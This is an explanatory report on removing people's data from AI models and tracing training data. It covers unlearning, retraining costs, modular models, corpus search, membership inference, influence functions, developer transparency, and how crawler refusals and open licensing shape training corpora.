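PALU performed well on two of the three models, but in one set of tests it halved Llama's score on general reasoning. No method in the study combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning.

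An edit can survive compression. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds that 8-bit compression usually preserves more of the edit than 4-bit compression, which rounds more coarsely. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a newer method whose edits largely survive even 4-bit compression. On a benchmark of books, measures of remaining memorization and knowledge both fell slightly after compression, but on news articles, the measure of remaining knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8.

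For now, editing works more like a filter inside the model than like deletion. Unlike an output filter, it stays with the model when someone downloads a copy, though that person may undo it by compressing the model or training it further.

### The cost of retraining

Retraining from scratch ensures that the deleted pages have no influence on the new model's parameters, but it can be very expensive. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. This took 512 Nvidia H100 chips three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Computation grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a model with 100 times the parameters and ten times the tokens would cost about $74 million, not including post-training.

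Retraining a model costs the same for one objection as for ten thousand, so developers could collect objections and retrain occasionally, but people could then wait a long time to be removed. California gives businesses 45 days to answer an ordinary deletion request and lets them extend that to 90. A developer that had to meet the 90-day limit by retraining would need at least four training runs a year.

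Even a retrained model can produce something close to what the developer removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people's own photographs in its training data include the character. Similarly, a model retrained without the party photo could learn Ines's face from another guest's picture.

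### Building models in removable parts

Sharding divides the corpus into parts so that removing a page requires less retraining. A developer might make 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions. To remove one page, it retrains only the model trained on that page, which takes a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all 20.

The saving shrinks quickly for someone who appears on many pages. If 40 pages are spread at random among 20 parts, about 17 parts will contain at least one of them on average. Sorting the pages by person would solve this, but the developer would first have to identify everyone in the corpus. Bogen and colleagues add that developers can't apply such designs to models already trained in the ordinary way, and that the designs remain very expensive for large generative models.

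FlexOlmo instead gives each data owner a removable module. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token.

A newspaper that wanted to contribute would start from a shared public model, freeze its parameters, and train a new expert on its own archive, along with a row of numbers that determines when the router uses that expert. It would hand over the expert and the row but keep the archive. Every owner trains against the same frozen model, so the experts can work together without the owners pooling their data. The newspaper can withdraw by having its expert and router row removed, which requires no retraining.

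Shi and colleagues used 24 tasks to test a version trained on public data and three specialist collections (maths, code and educational text). The method in the second row of the table is similar to sharding because it averages the predictions of separately trained models.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Separate models, averaged predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
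| Joint training, equal computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, equal data but about twice the computation | 51.5 |

Joint training on all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo but used about twice the computation. The performance loss from making a collection removable therefore seems modest, at least at this scale. In a larger version with eight experts, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks.

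Modules can leak some of their data while they are in use. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 maths documents to see how many they could recover almost word for word. They recovered 1.6% from the maths model alone, 0.7% from FlexOlmo with its maths expert, and 0.1% from a model not trained on the maths collection. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the result.

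FlexOlmo serves data owners better than data subjects. If Ines's health forum had its own expert, the forum could withdraw it, but Ines couldn't withdraw just her post. The forum could retrain its expert without the post, which would take much less compute than retraining the whole model. In Shi and colleagues' setup, each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the public model's total. But if the public model had also trained on a copy of the post from Common Crawl, retraining the forum's expert wouldn't remove what the public model had learned from that copy.

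### One person on 40 pages

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 40 pages about Ines: the newspaper story, 31 copies or rewrites of it, five pages of running club results, two photo captions and the forum post. She asks the developer to remove her. The developer searches its corpus for her full name and finds 35 pages. The search misses three rewrites that misspell her surname, a caption that uses only her first name, and the forum post, which gives only her username.

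If the developer retrains without the 35 pages, the new model can still learn about Ines's part in the strike from the three rewrites. If it edits the current model instead, it has to make the 32 versions of the story less likely while keeping everything else the model learned about the strike. Those aims conflict because the same sentences often describe both Ines and the strike.

Finding all 40 pages still wouldn't stop a model from inferring facts about Ines from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues note that such inference is possible even after retraining. A coworker who told a chatbot about Ines's age, job and long absence from work might get "back surgery" as a likely explanation for the absence.

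Web search is a more direct route, because the newspaper story is still online and a chatbot with a search tool can find and summarise it, whatever the developer has done to the model's parameters. The EDPB also worries that a model connected to web search could identify people who meant to post anonymously. In Ines's case, a chatbot might connect her posts on the health forum to the running club's site through the username they share. To prevent this, the developer would have to filter the chatbot's search results as well as the information stored in the model.

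A chatbot may also keep notes about Ines from earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted secrets in an AI assistant's stored chat histories and then deleted the original records. The assistant had also stored summaries, and in the worst case it still revealed 20% of the secrets word for word. Rewriting the summaries cut this to 11%, and deleting them too cut it to zero. If Ines's friend had discussed her with such an assistant, removing her from the model's training data would not delete those notes.

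### A right that applies only to future models

Because filters let some information through and edits to a model can fail, often the most dependable thing a developer can offer is to leave someone's pages out of the training data for later models. That is less than most people would expect when they ask a company to remove them. It also rewards developers for training before people find out, because a late objection has very little effect on them.

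Leaving Ines's pages out of future training is still worthwhile because it takes the developer little effort, and later models learn nothing from the pages the developer finds. Deleting those pages from the corpus also protects her immediately from anyone with access to it. Waiting for the next model does her little harm if the current one has memorized nothing about her, as is likely for a forum post that appeared only once.

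Someone whose story dozens of sites have copied also needs protection in the meantime. For sensitive data, the EDPB's draft asks developers to filter the output now and consider unlearning in the longer term. Privacy World objects to counting filters in the developer's favour when regulators weigh its interests against people's rights, because this rewards effort rather than reducing the effect on people. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as a full response to a person's objection. A developer that relies on one should also say when it will replace the current model. Otherwise, it could keep selling that model indefinitely and never have to act on the objection.

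## Recording and tracing what a model was trained on

A developer can leave Ines's pages out of its next model only if it can find them, and nobody else can check that it did so unless the developer kept records. A provenance record documents where each part of a training corpus came from, when the developer collected it, on what terms, and how it was later changed. Recording and tracing training data involves four main tasks, each of which needs a different kind of access.

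| Task | Method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the corpus | Datasheets and licence audits | Its makers' notes and original sources |
| Search the corpus | A text index | A full copy of the corpus |
| Test from outside whether a text was in it | Membership inference | The probabilities the model gives to each token |
| Link the model's output to training data | Text matching or influence functions | The corpus and, for influence functions, the model's parameters |

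### Describing a corpus

A datasheet is a set of written answers about how and why someone made a dataset. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The questions cover the dataset's purpose and contents, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues recommend that makers read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they notice problems while they can still avoid them.

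*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists questions that apply only to data about people: whether the data came from those people or from third parties, whether they knew about the collection and consented, and whether they can revoke consent later. For a web corpus containing Ines's forum post, the answers would be that it came from a third party and that she neither knew nor consented. *Data Cards* (2022), a similar template, includes a prompt for justifying the use of data without consent.

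Many such records are wrong or missing. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, audits the licences on popular datasets. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, often to make models more helpful or less harmful. They traced the datasets back through papers, websites and code repositories to their original authors, and compared the authors' licences with those listed on three sites where developers look for data.

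| Site | Datasets with no licence listed | Datasets with a label that is too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

After the audit, only about 30% of the datasets still had no known licence. Many errors arose because contributors mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Of 352 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial use, Hugging Face listed 113 as open to commercial use. The group also built a tool that summarises the sources, licences and languages in any combination of these datasets.

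A correct licence can still conflict with the terms of the sites the data came from. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets. Only a quarter of the text datasets had non-commercial licences, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. Often this was because an AI company's model had written some of the text, and the company's terms forbid using it to build a competitor. YouTube was by far the largest source of speech and video, with nearly a million hours of each. The licence on such a dataset sets out what its makers permit, but it doesn't show whether the people speaking in the videos agreed.

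Records also disappear as datasets go into models and models go into products. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined datasets with permissive licences, which allow almost any use if the licence text and copyright notice stay attached. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of them. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 28% kept the dataset's notice, and of the applications built on properly documented models, only 6% kept the model's notice. The researchers could link only about a quarter of some 152,000 Hugging Face models to a named training dataset, counting models that had at least one like or were the basis of a model that did.

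These audits check what rightsholders and websites allow, not whether data subjects agreed. If a copyright notice that fits in one small file gets lost this often, a record of Ines's objection would probably get lost too.

### Searching trillions of words

Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long. Infini-gram, a search engine presented in *Infini-gram* (2024), sorts the corpus in advance, using a list called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text. For the text "back pain after back surgery", the array lists the five starting positions in alphabetical order of what follows:

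| Position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 3 | after back surgery |
| 1 | back pain after back surgery |
| 4 | back surgery |
| 2 | pain after back surgery |
| 5 | surgery |

Both occurrences of "back" are now in neighbouring rows. To find a phrase, the program checks whether the phrase belongs above or below the middle row, discards the other half, and repeats this with the remaining half. Searching a list of 5 trillion rows takes about 43 steps.

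The real index uses tokens instead of words and takes up 7 bytes per token. Infini-gram's developers indexed four open corpora, including C4, with a total of 5 trillion tokens, so the index takes up about 35 terabytes. It can stay on ordinary disks, and searching it doesn't require the specialised chips that run AI models.

If C4 contains Ines's post, she could find it by searching for one distinctive sentence from it. A developer looking for rewrites of the newspaper story could search for a quotation from Ines, which would also find versions that misspell her surname. Both searches match only exact wording, so they would miss translations and paraphrases.

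### From an answer to matching text

OLMoTrace uses an infini-gram index to match a model's answers with its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, built it for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The program finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence.
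2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, favouring long passages with rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so an average answer of 458 tokens yields 23 passages.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by relevance to the question and answer, using BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight.

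For one OLMo model, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds on average. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the words and displayed training documents that contained them, so a user could open one and judge whether the source was reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example about a living person, the singer Celine Dion, in which the matching passages include her date and place of birth.

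Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. Thousands of pages may give Dion's date of birth, and the model may have learned it from all of them, including pages that word it differently. OLMoTrace shows at most ten documents for each passage. When the researchers had another AI model rate relevance, the top-ranked document scored an average of 1.82 out of 3, so even the best match is often only partly about the same subject.

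A document can also influence an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse than another method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the matching text. Similarly, a chatbot that paraphrased Ines's post might leave no match long enough to find.

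### Testing from outside

Few developers let outsiders search their training data. Without that access, a tester can use membership inference to try to tell from the model alone whether it was trained on a particular text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the task as calculating a score from the model's response to the text and classifying the text as training data if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score uses the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text well. Training on a post lowers its loss, but a post full of common phrases has a low loss anyway. A better test compares the model with similar models, only some of which were trained on the post. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these comparison models shadow models. If the tested model's results on the post are closer to those of the shadow models trained on it, the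 post was probably in the tested model's corpus. This test takes a lot of computation because the tester has to train every shadow model.

Tests that need less computation work poorly on large language models. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes how Duan and colleagues tried several on the Pythia models and found them barely better than guessing. A model trained about once on each text in a huge corpus retains little trace of any one of them. Near-duplicates add to the problem, since a model trained only on a close copy of Ines's post may respond as if it had been trained on the post itself. Some other studies got better results largely because of how the researchers chose their texts. For example, if all the texts from outside the corpus are newer, a test can succeed by detecting recent topics.

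More powerful tests help only somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest to models with up to 1 billion parameters, training their comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens from C4. In practical settings, the test's AUC was below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the test gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the corpus, so guessing would score 0.5. A regulator could hardly rely on such a test to decide whether a particular post was in a corpus.

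Testing a whole collection is much easier because weak signals add up. Suppose training raises the average score of a forum's posts by a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. A post from the corpus would then score higher than one from outside it only about 53% of the time. With 10,000 posts of each kind, the difference between the averages would be about seven times its standard error, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

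The health forum's operator might therefore be able to show that a developer trained on its archive, if the operator had similar posts that the developer could not have collected, but Ines couldn't show this for her post alone.

### Estimating what caused an answer

Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output or behaviour. Researchers also use it to study where a model's values come from. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this requires a separate training run for each example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

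The estimate combines how a training example z affected the model's parameters with how those parameters affect the loss on an answer q:

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the training example z, a list giving the rate at which the loss on z changes as each parameter increases, and g(q) is the gradient for the answer. H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly these rates change as the parameters change, averaged over the training data. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data. The raised T means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A positive score means that the model would probably be worse at predicting the answer if the developer had left z out.

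Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for a training example and (1, 2) for an answer. Without H, the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, the second product counts a quarter as much and the score falls to 2.5.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods. GradSim leaves H out. TrackStar estimates it from how gradients vary together across examples. K-FAC builds each layer's part of H from much smaller tables. The formula also assumes that developers trained the model until its loss reached a minimum, which they rarely do with large models. Even an exact calculation might not be conclusive, since retraining on the same data with different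 random settings can change the result.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether these methods find the right data. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained a second set without the examples that taught a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the first set answered correctly, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training examples were among those they had removed.

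The best methods did well on one grammatical pattern, where up to 86% of the top ten results were examples the researchers had removed. For facts, the best figures were 35% on one corpus and 26% on the other. When K-FAC was used to search Wikipedia for the source of a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top results mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. A search for the source of a claim about Ines's back might therefore return pages about other people's operations.

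The problem persists in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 results in only 30% to 55% of cases. The methods also require a lot of computation, because they have to score every training example for relevance to every query. *Influcoder* (2026) calls this prohibitive for the largest modern corpora.

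It is also unclear whether influence functions are better than keyword search. Influcoder reports that influence functions are consistently better at tracing facts and finding toxic training data, while *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds conflicting evidence, with BM25, a keyword search method, ahead on some benchmarks and behind on others. For a username as rare as Ines's, keyword search is the obvious place to start.

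Developers should not use a high influence score to decide whom to pay or what to delete. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair payments or unwarranted blame. In their experiment, deleting the sentences that supported a fact often didn't remove the fact from the model. The Wikipedia model trained without those sentences still answered about 60% of the affected questions correctly, though the multiple-choice format may have helped.

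### What open and closed developers disclose

OLMo is unusual in that outsiders can attempt all four tasks. According to OLMo-Detect, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are the only open language models that give full access to the data from every stage of training.

Most companies disclose far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 criteria for their main models. Twelve criteria concern how the company acquired its data. Another five concern the data's size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the company describes it in enough detail for someone to recreate it.

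| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

The index is a year old. Several of these companies have since published the summaries that EU law requires, which would probably raise some scores, but those summaries don't let anyone search the data.

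Developers can also release a model's parameters without releasing its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all let people download their models in the index, but the only property of the training data they disclosed was its size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

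Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. IBM's perfect score shows that a large company can disclose its data anyway, though its incentives may differ. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as other companies on disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build models. Business customers may ask about legal risks that users of a free chatbot may not consider.

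### Records without consent

A developer can keep a complete record of its training data without getting consent from the people who appear in it. If OLMo's corpus contains Ines's post, she can find it there, but nobody asked her before adding it. Researchers were able to discover passports and children's faces in CommonPool because the dataset is open, but only after those images had been included.

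Consent without records has the opposite problem. A developer might respect every refusal, but outsiders would have to take its word for it. Wan and colleagues give companies credit for naming their crawler and explaining how to opt out. This tells a site owner how to refuse, but not whether the refusal worked. To check that, an auditor would need a record like this for each file:

| Record | What an auditor could check |
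|---|---|
| Web address, crawler name and date of collection | Whether the site was refusing that crawler at the time |
| Saved copy of robots.txt and the site's terms | What the refusal covered |
| Supplier, if someone else collected the file | Whether the supplier passed on any refusal |
| Fingerprint of the file | Whether it matches a work on an opt-out registry |
| Dates of any objection and deletion, and the models trained on the file | Whether the developer left the file out of later models |

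The auditor would also need to know that this was the corpus the developer had used. The developer could publish a hash of the corpus before training, which would let the auditor detect any later change to the files. But the developer could still have trained on other data, so the auditor would have to inspect the training logs too.

### Who should be able to search

A searchable corpus also makes people easier to find. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could expose personal information in the training data. If the health forum's pages were in a public index, Ines could check for her post in seconds. A colleague who knew her username could do the same, even if Ines had since deleted the post from the forum.

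One solution is to let only vetted auditors search. The developer would keep the index on its own computers and log every query, and the auditors could take counts and yes-or-no answers but not documents. Ines could send an auditor a sentence from her post, with evidence that she wrote it, and learn whether the sentence was in the corpus. Requiring that evidence would stop her colleague from making the same request.

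Auditors could also protect people who never ask. They could check a random sample of files against the refusals in force when the developer collected those files, without having to search for anyone by name. If 1% of the files came from sites that had refused, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such file about 95% of the time.

In the 2025 index, at least 11 of the 13 companies got no credit for giving an outsider direct access to their data. If more companies offer this access, a regulator should choose the auditors, because a developer could pick auditors unlikely to find much. The researchers who audited CommonPool didn't need its curators' permission, and they might never have been given access if those curators had run a vetting system.

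## What refusals do to the training data and the model

If developers honoured every refusal, models would learn from a different set of pages. That matters for alignment if the missing pages would have changed what a model presents as true or how it treats people. Researchers have measured some of the effects on models' knowledge, but hardly any on their values.

### News sites and misinformation sites

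*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates mainly English-language news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had widened since September 2023, when the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

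Refusals can change the mix of a corpus considerably when reputable sites refuse more often than unreliable ones. In May 2025, about 53% of reputable news sites barred GPTBot, compared with about 5% of misinformation sites. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pages from reputable news sites and 100 from misinformation sites, spread evenly across the sites in each group. If the developer obeys those rules, it keeps 470 pages from reputable sites and 95 from misinformation sites. The share of pages from misinformation sites rises from 9% to 17%.

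The real gap between reputable and misinformation sites is probably smaller, because some sites block crawlers without mentioning them in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused to serve them. On these figures, at least 42% of reputable sites block ClaudeBot by one method or the other, compared with at most about 29% of misinformation sites.

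None of this shows that models now repeat more falsehoods, because the study didn't examine training data or test any model. Developers also filter what they collect, and a filter that favours educational text may remove a lot of misinformation, though a well-written conspiracy theory could pass.

### Training with and without the refusing sites

A more direct approach is to train two models that differ only in whether the corpus includes the refusing sites. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational English web pages. They removed every site that barred at least one AI crawler on a list in January 2025, which cut the token count by 8%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they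 had refused.

| Training corpus | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5 |
| Without sites that refused | 42.8 |
| Without sites that refused or any listed news publisher | 42.6 |

The model trained without the refusing sites scored slightly higher, but only because of one test, which involved working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, it would be 0.3 points behind. Some of the other tests could hardly have revealed a difference. On a set of everyday questions with five possible answers, both models scored between 20% and 21%, about what guessing would achieve. This is good evidence that refusals did little harm to small models, but weaker evidence about large ones, which can learn far more from each source.

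Removing the news publishers didn't even lower scores on questions about political claims or facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute this to other sites republishing the articles. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-token passage with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267% still did after the refusing sites were removed. The result is reassuring for developers, but it also means that much of what a newspaper has refused to provide is still in the corpus.

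Refusals had more effect on some specialised knowledge. The model trained without the refusing sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions containing deliberately altered facts. Fan and colleagues suggest that training on news articles helps models answer such altered questions correctly. If so, losing reputable news could make a model easier to mislead even if it can recall as many facts.

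Researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the refusing sites, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens with some of those sites restored. Restoring medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring news sites made no consistent difference. But the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, so the comparison doesn't show that medical text is more valuable per page.

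Removing the refusing sites barely changed the mix of topics and formats in the corpus. The share of news articles fell a little and the share of personal blogs rose, so people writing about their own lives made up more of what remained.

### Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how Swiss developers applied refusals at a much larger scale when building the Apertus models, which have 8 billion or 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The developers listed the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, and fetched each one's robots.txt file in January 2025. If a site barred any of the AI crawlers on their list, they deleted the barred text from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

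That is much closer to what a site owner expects from a refusal than the usual practice of checking robots.txt only when a crawler visits. It still missed smaller domains and anyone who refused after January 2025. The developers also treated a missing robots.txt file as permission.

The models were trained with a method called Goldfish loss to reduce memorization. During pretraining, the model skips learning to predict about one token in 50. A calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones, so the model skips the same tokens each time it sees the same passage. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict the skipped tokens without having learned them, and is likely to diverge from the original text.

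The developers tested this by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the corpus, some of them 128 times. When the models were given the opening of a passage, their continuations were on average no closer to the original for planted passages than for passages the developers hadn't planted. But the model can still learn a whole text from versions with different gaps, and even a different line break can change the calculation that places them. Of the 10,672 planted passages, the models largely reproduced 22, all from works with many versions on the web, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The method would therefore protect Ines's forum post better than the much-copied newspaper story.

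The scores below are for models before post-training.

| Model | General language tests | Factual knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model beat the Llama model of its size on factual knowledge, while the larger one scored well below its rivals. After post-training, the larger model also trailed Llama 3.3 70B in maths and coding, by 54.4 to 74.3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had extra training in those subjects. The models differ in their languages, sources and training methods, and nobody trained a second Apertus with the refusing sites left in. These scores show that a developer can respect refusals and still build a useful model, but they don't show how much respecting refusals reduced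 the model's performance.

### Openly licensed text

A stricter approach is to train only on text whose owners have given permission or whose copyright has expired. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose.

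"The Common Pile v0.1" describes two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, trained on public domain and openly licensed text, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar training budgets but used unlicensed text. Both were behind Qwen3 8B, a leading small model of the time, on most tests. Qwen3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the gap reflects the amount of training as well as the type of text. The smaller amount of training is itself partly a result of the licensing restriction, since the developers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even 2 trillion tokens.

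Comma was good at academic subjects and code, but weaker at everyday common sense, such as predicting what someone will do next. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport. People who write about their knitting or back pain rarely think to add an open licence, while institutions use them as a matter of policy.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to openly licensed data. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on nine corpora, at four sizes up to 1.7 billion parameters. At every size, models trained on the filtered Common Pile used for Comma, or on the English part of Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, scored below those trained on any curated corpus of mixed or unspecified licensing. MixtureVitae came close to FineWeb-Edu at the largest size,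 but it isn't purely licensed, because it also includes AI-generated text and material its makers consider low-risk (*MixtureVitae*, 2025). It also caught up mainly on two tests that favour models trained on questions and instructions. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59.

Small models trained on the Common Pile can still perform well. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces one, the 1.8-billion-parameter TinyComma, and reports that it outperforms other open models of its size. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing alone doesn't predict performance, because filtering and the choice of sources also matter.

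The Common Pile also draws on an archive of 40 million pages of US court decisions, which routinely name the people involved. Its makers masked email addresses and phone numbers, but nobody asked for consent from the people whose divorces or bankruptcies the courts had decided.

### Who drops out

Large sites refuse far more often than small ones. Lawenda cites Longpre and colleagues' finding that 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains in three training corpora had restrictive rules for AI crawlers, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Lawenda expected refusal to depend partly on resources, because large publishers have lawyers, technical staff and archives they can sell, but warns that popularity is only a rough measure of resources. But thousands of small Czech shops without these advantages also refuse, because of platform defaults.

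Refusals removed a larger share of Apertus's English training text than of its text in other languages, and the losses outside English were mostly in widely used European languages. By themselves, refusals would therefore slightly increase the share of smaller languages in the training data. But a language with only a few substantial websites could lose much of its news or literature from the data if two or three of them refused.

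A rule requiring permission first would affect those languages much more. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest collection of openly licensed German text, about 155 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is roughly a seventh of what the smaller Comma run used, even though German is among the languages with the most text on the web. Gienapp calls openly licensed text "critically scarce" outside English.

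These figures all concern decisions by site owners and rightsholders. None of the training experiments removed pages because someone named in them had objected. Such objections could skew a corpus differently, because people, whether patients or corrupt mayors, have most reason to object to stories that embarrass them.

### Models shaped by those who agree

If developers needed everyone's consent, models would learn only from people who said yes, and those people might differ from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 patients post on Ines's forum, and 200 of them are hiding their illness from an employer. If half of the other 800 agree to training but only a tenth of the 200 do, the developer keeps posts from 400 patients who aren't hiding their illness and 20 who are. Patients hiding their illness would then make up less than 5% of the people in the training data, down from 20% of the forum, and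 a model trained on it would learn less about why someone might keep an illness secret at work.

The experiments on refusals can't rule this out because they removed too little data. Fan and colleagues removed 8% of their tokens, and about 4% more when they also took out the news publishers. A rule that treated silence as refusal could remove most of the web. The Common Pile is a better guide to what would remain, and it lacks writing about everyday life.

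Developers may be able to bring sources back by paying them. The experiment with medical sites suggests that this can work even late in training, though it involved no licensing deals. Licensing works best for large organisations with something to sell, so it could bring back WebMD, but patients who are afraid of losing their jobs are unlikely to sell their forum posts.

Developers could also give more weight to underrepresented groups. Counting each of the 20 posts five times would restore the group to 20% of the forum. Kandpal and colleagues similarly repeated their better sources up to six times in the first Comma run, though they did so to improve test scores, not to represent people fairly. Weighting the forum would be harder because the developer would have to know which patients were hiding an illness, and the 20 who agreed may have less to lose than the 180 who didn't. Repetition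 also makes memorization more likely, so the extra privacy risk would fall on the few members of a cautious group who agreed.

The third reply is that web text was never representative. In FineWeb-2, the collection behind Apertus's multilingual data, ten of the more than 1,800 languages account for about three-quarters of the documents. Filters have also removed innocuous pages from minority communities, as in C4. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the existing web as a neutral standard, but further losses can still do harm, especially if they fall on groups that already write little online.

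The worry about refusals looks overstated at present for most general knowledge, because many pages repeat the same facts. The worry is more justified for experiences that few people describe publicly. If only a handful of patients have written about hiding an illness at work, other pages can't replace theirs.

### Knowledge and values

Almost all the tests described here have right answers. They can show whether a model correctly names the drug that treats an infection, but not whether its answers take a patient's complaint seriously or favour the employer in a dispute. Two models with the same score could still differ in what their answers favour or what they refuse to do.

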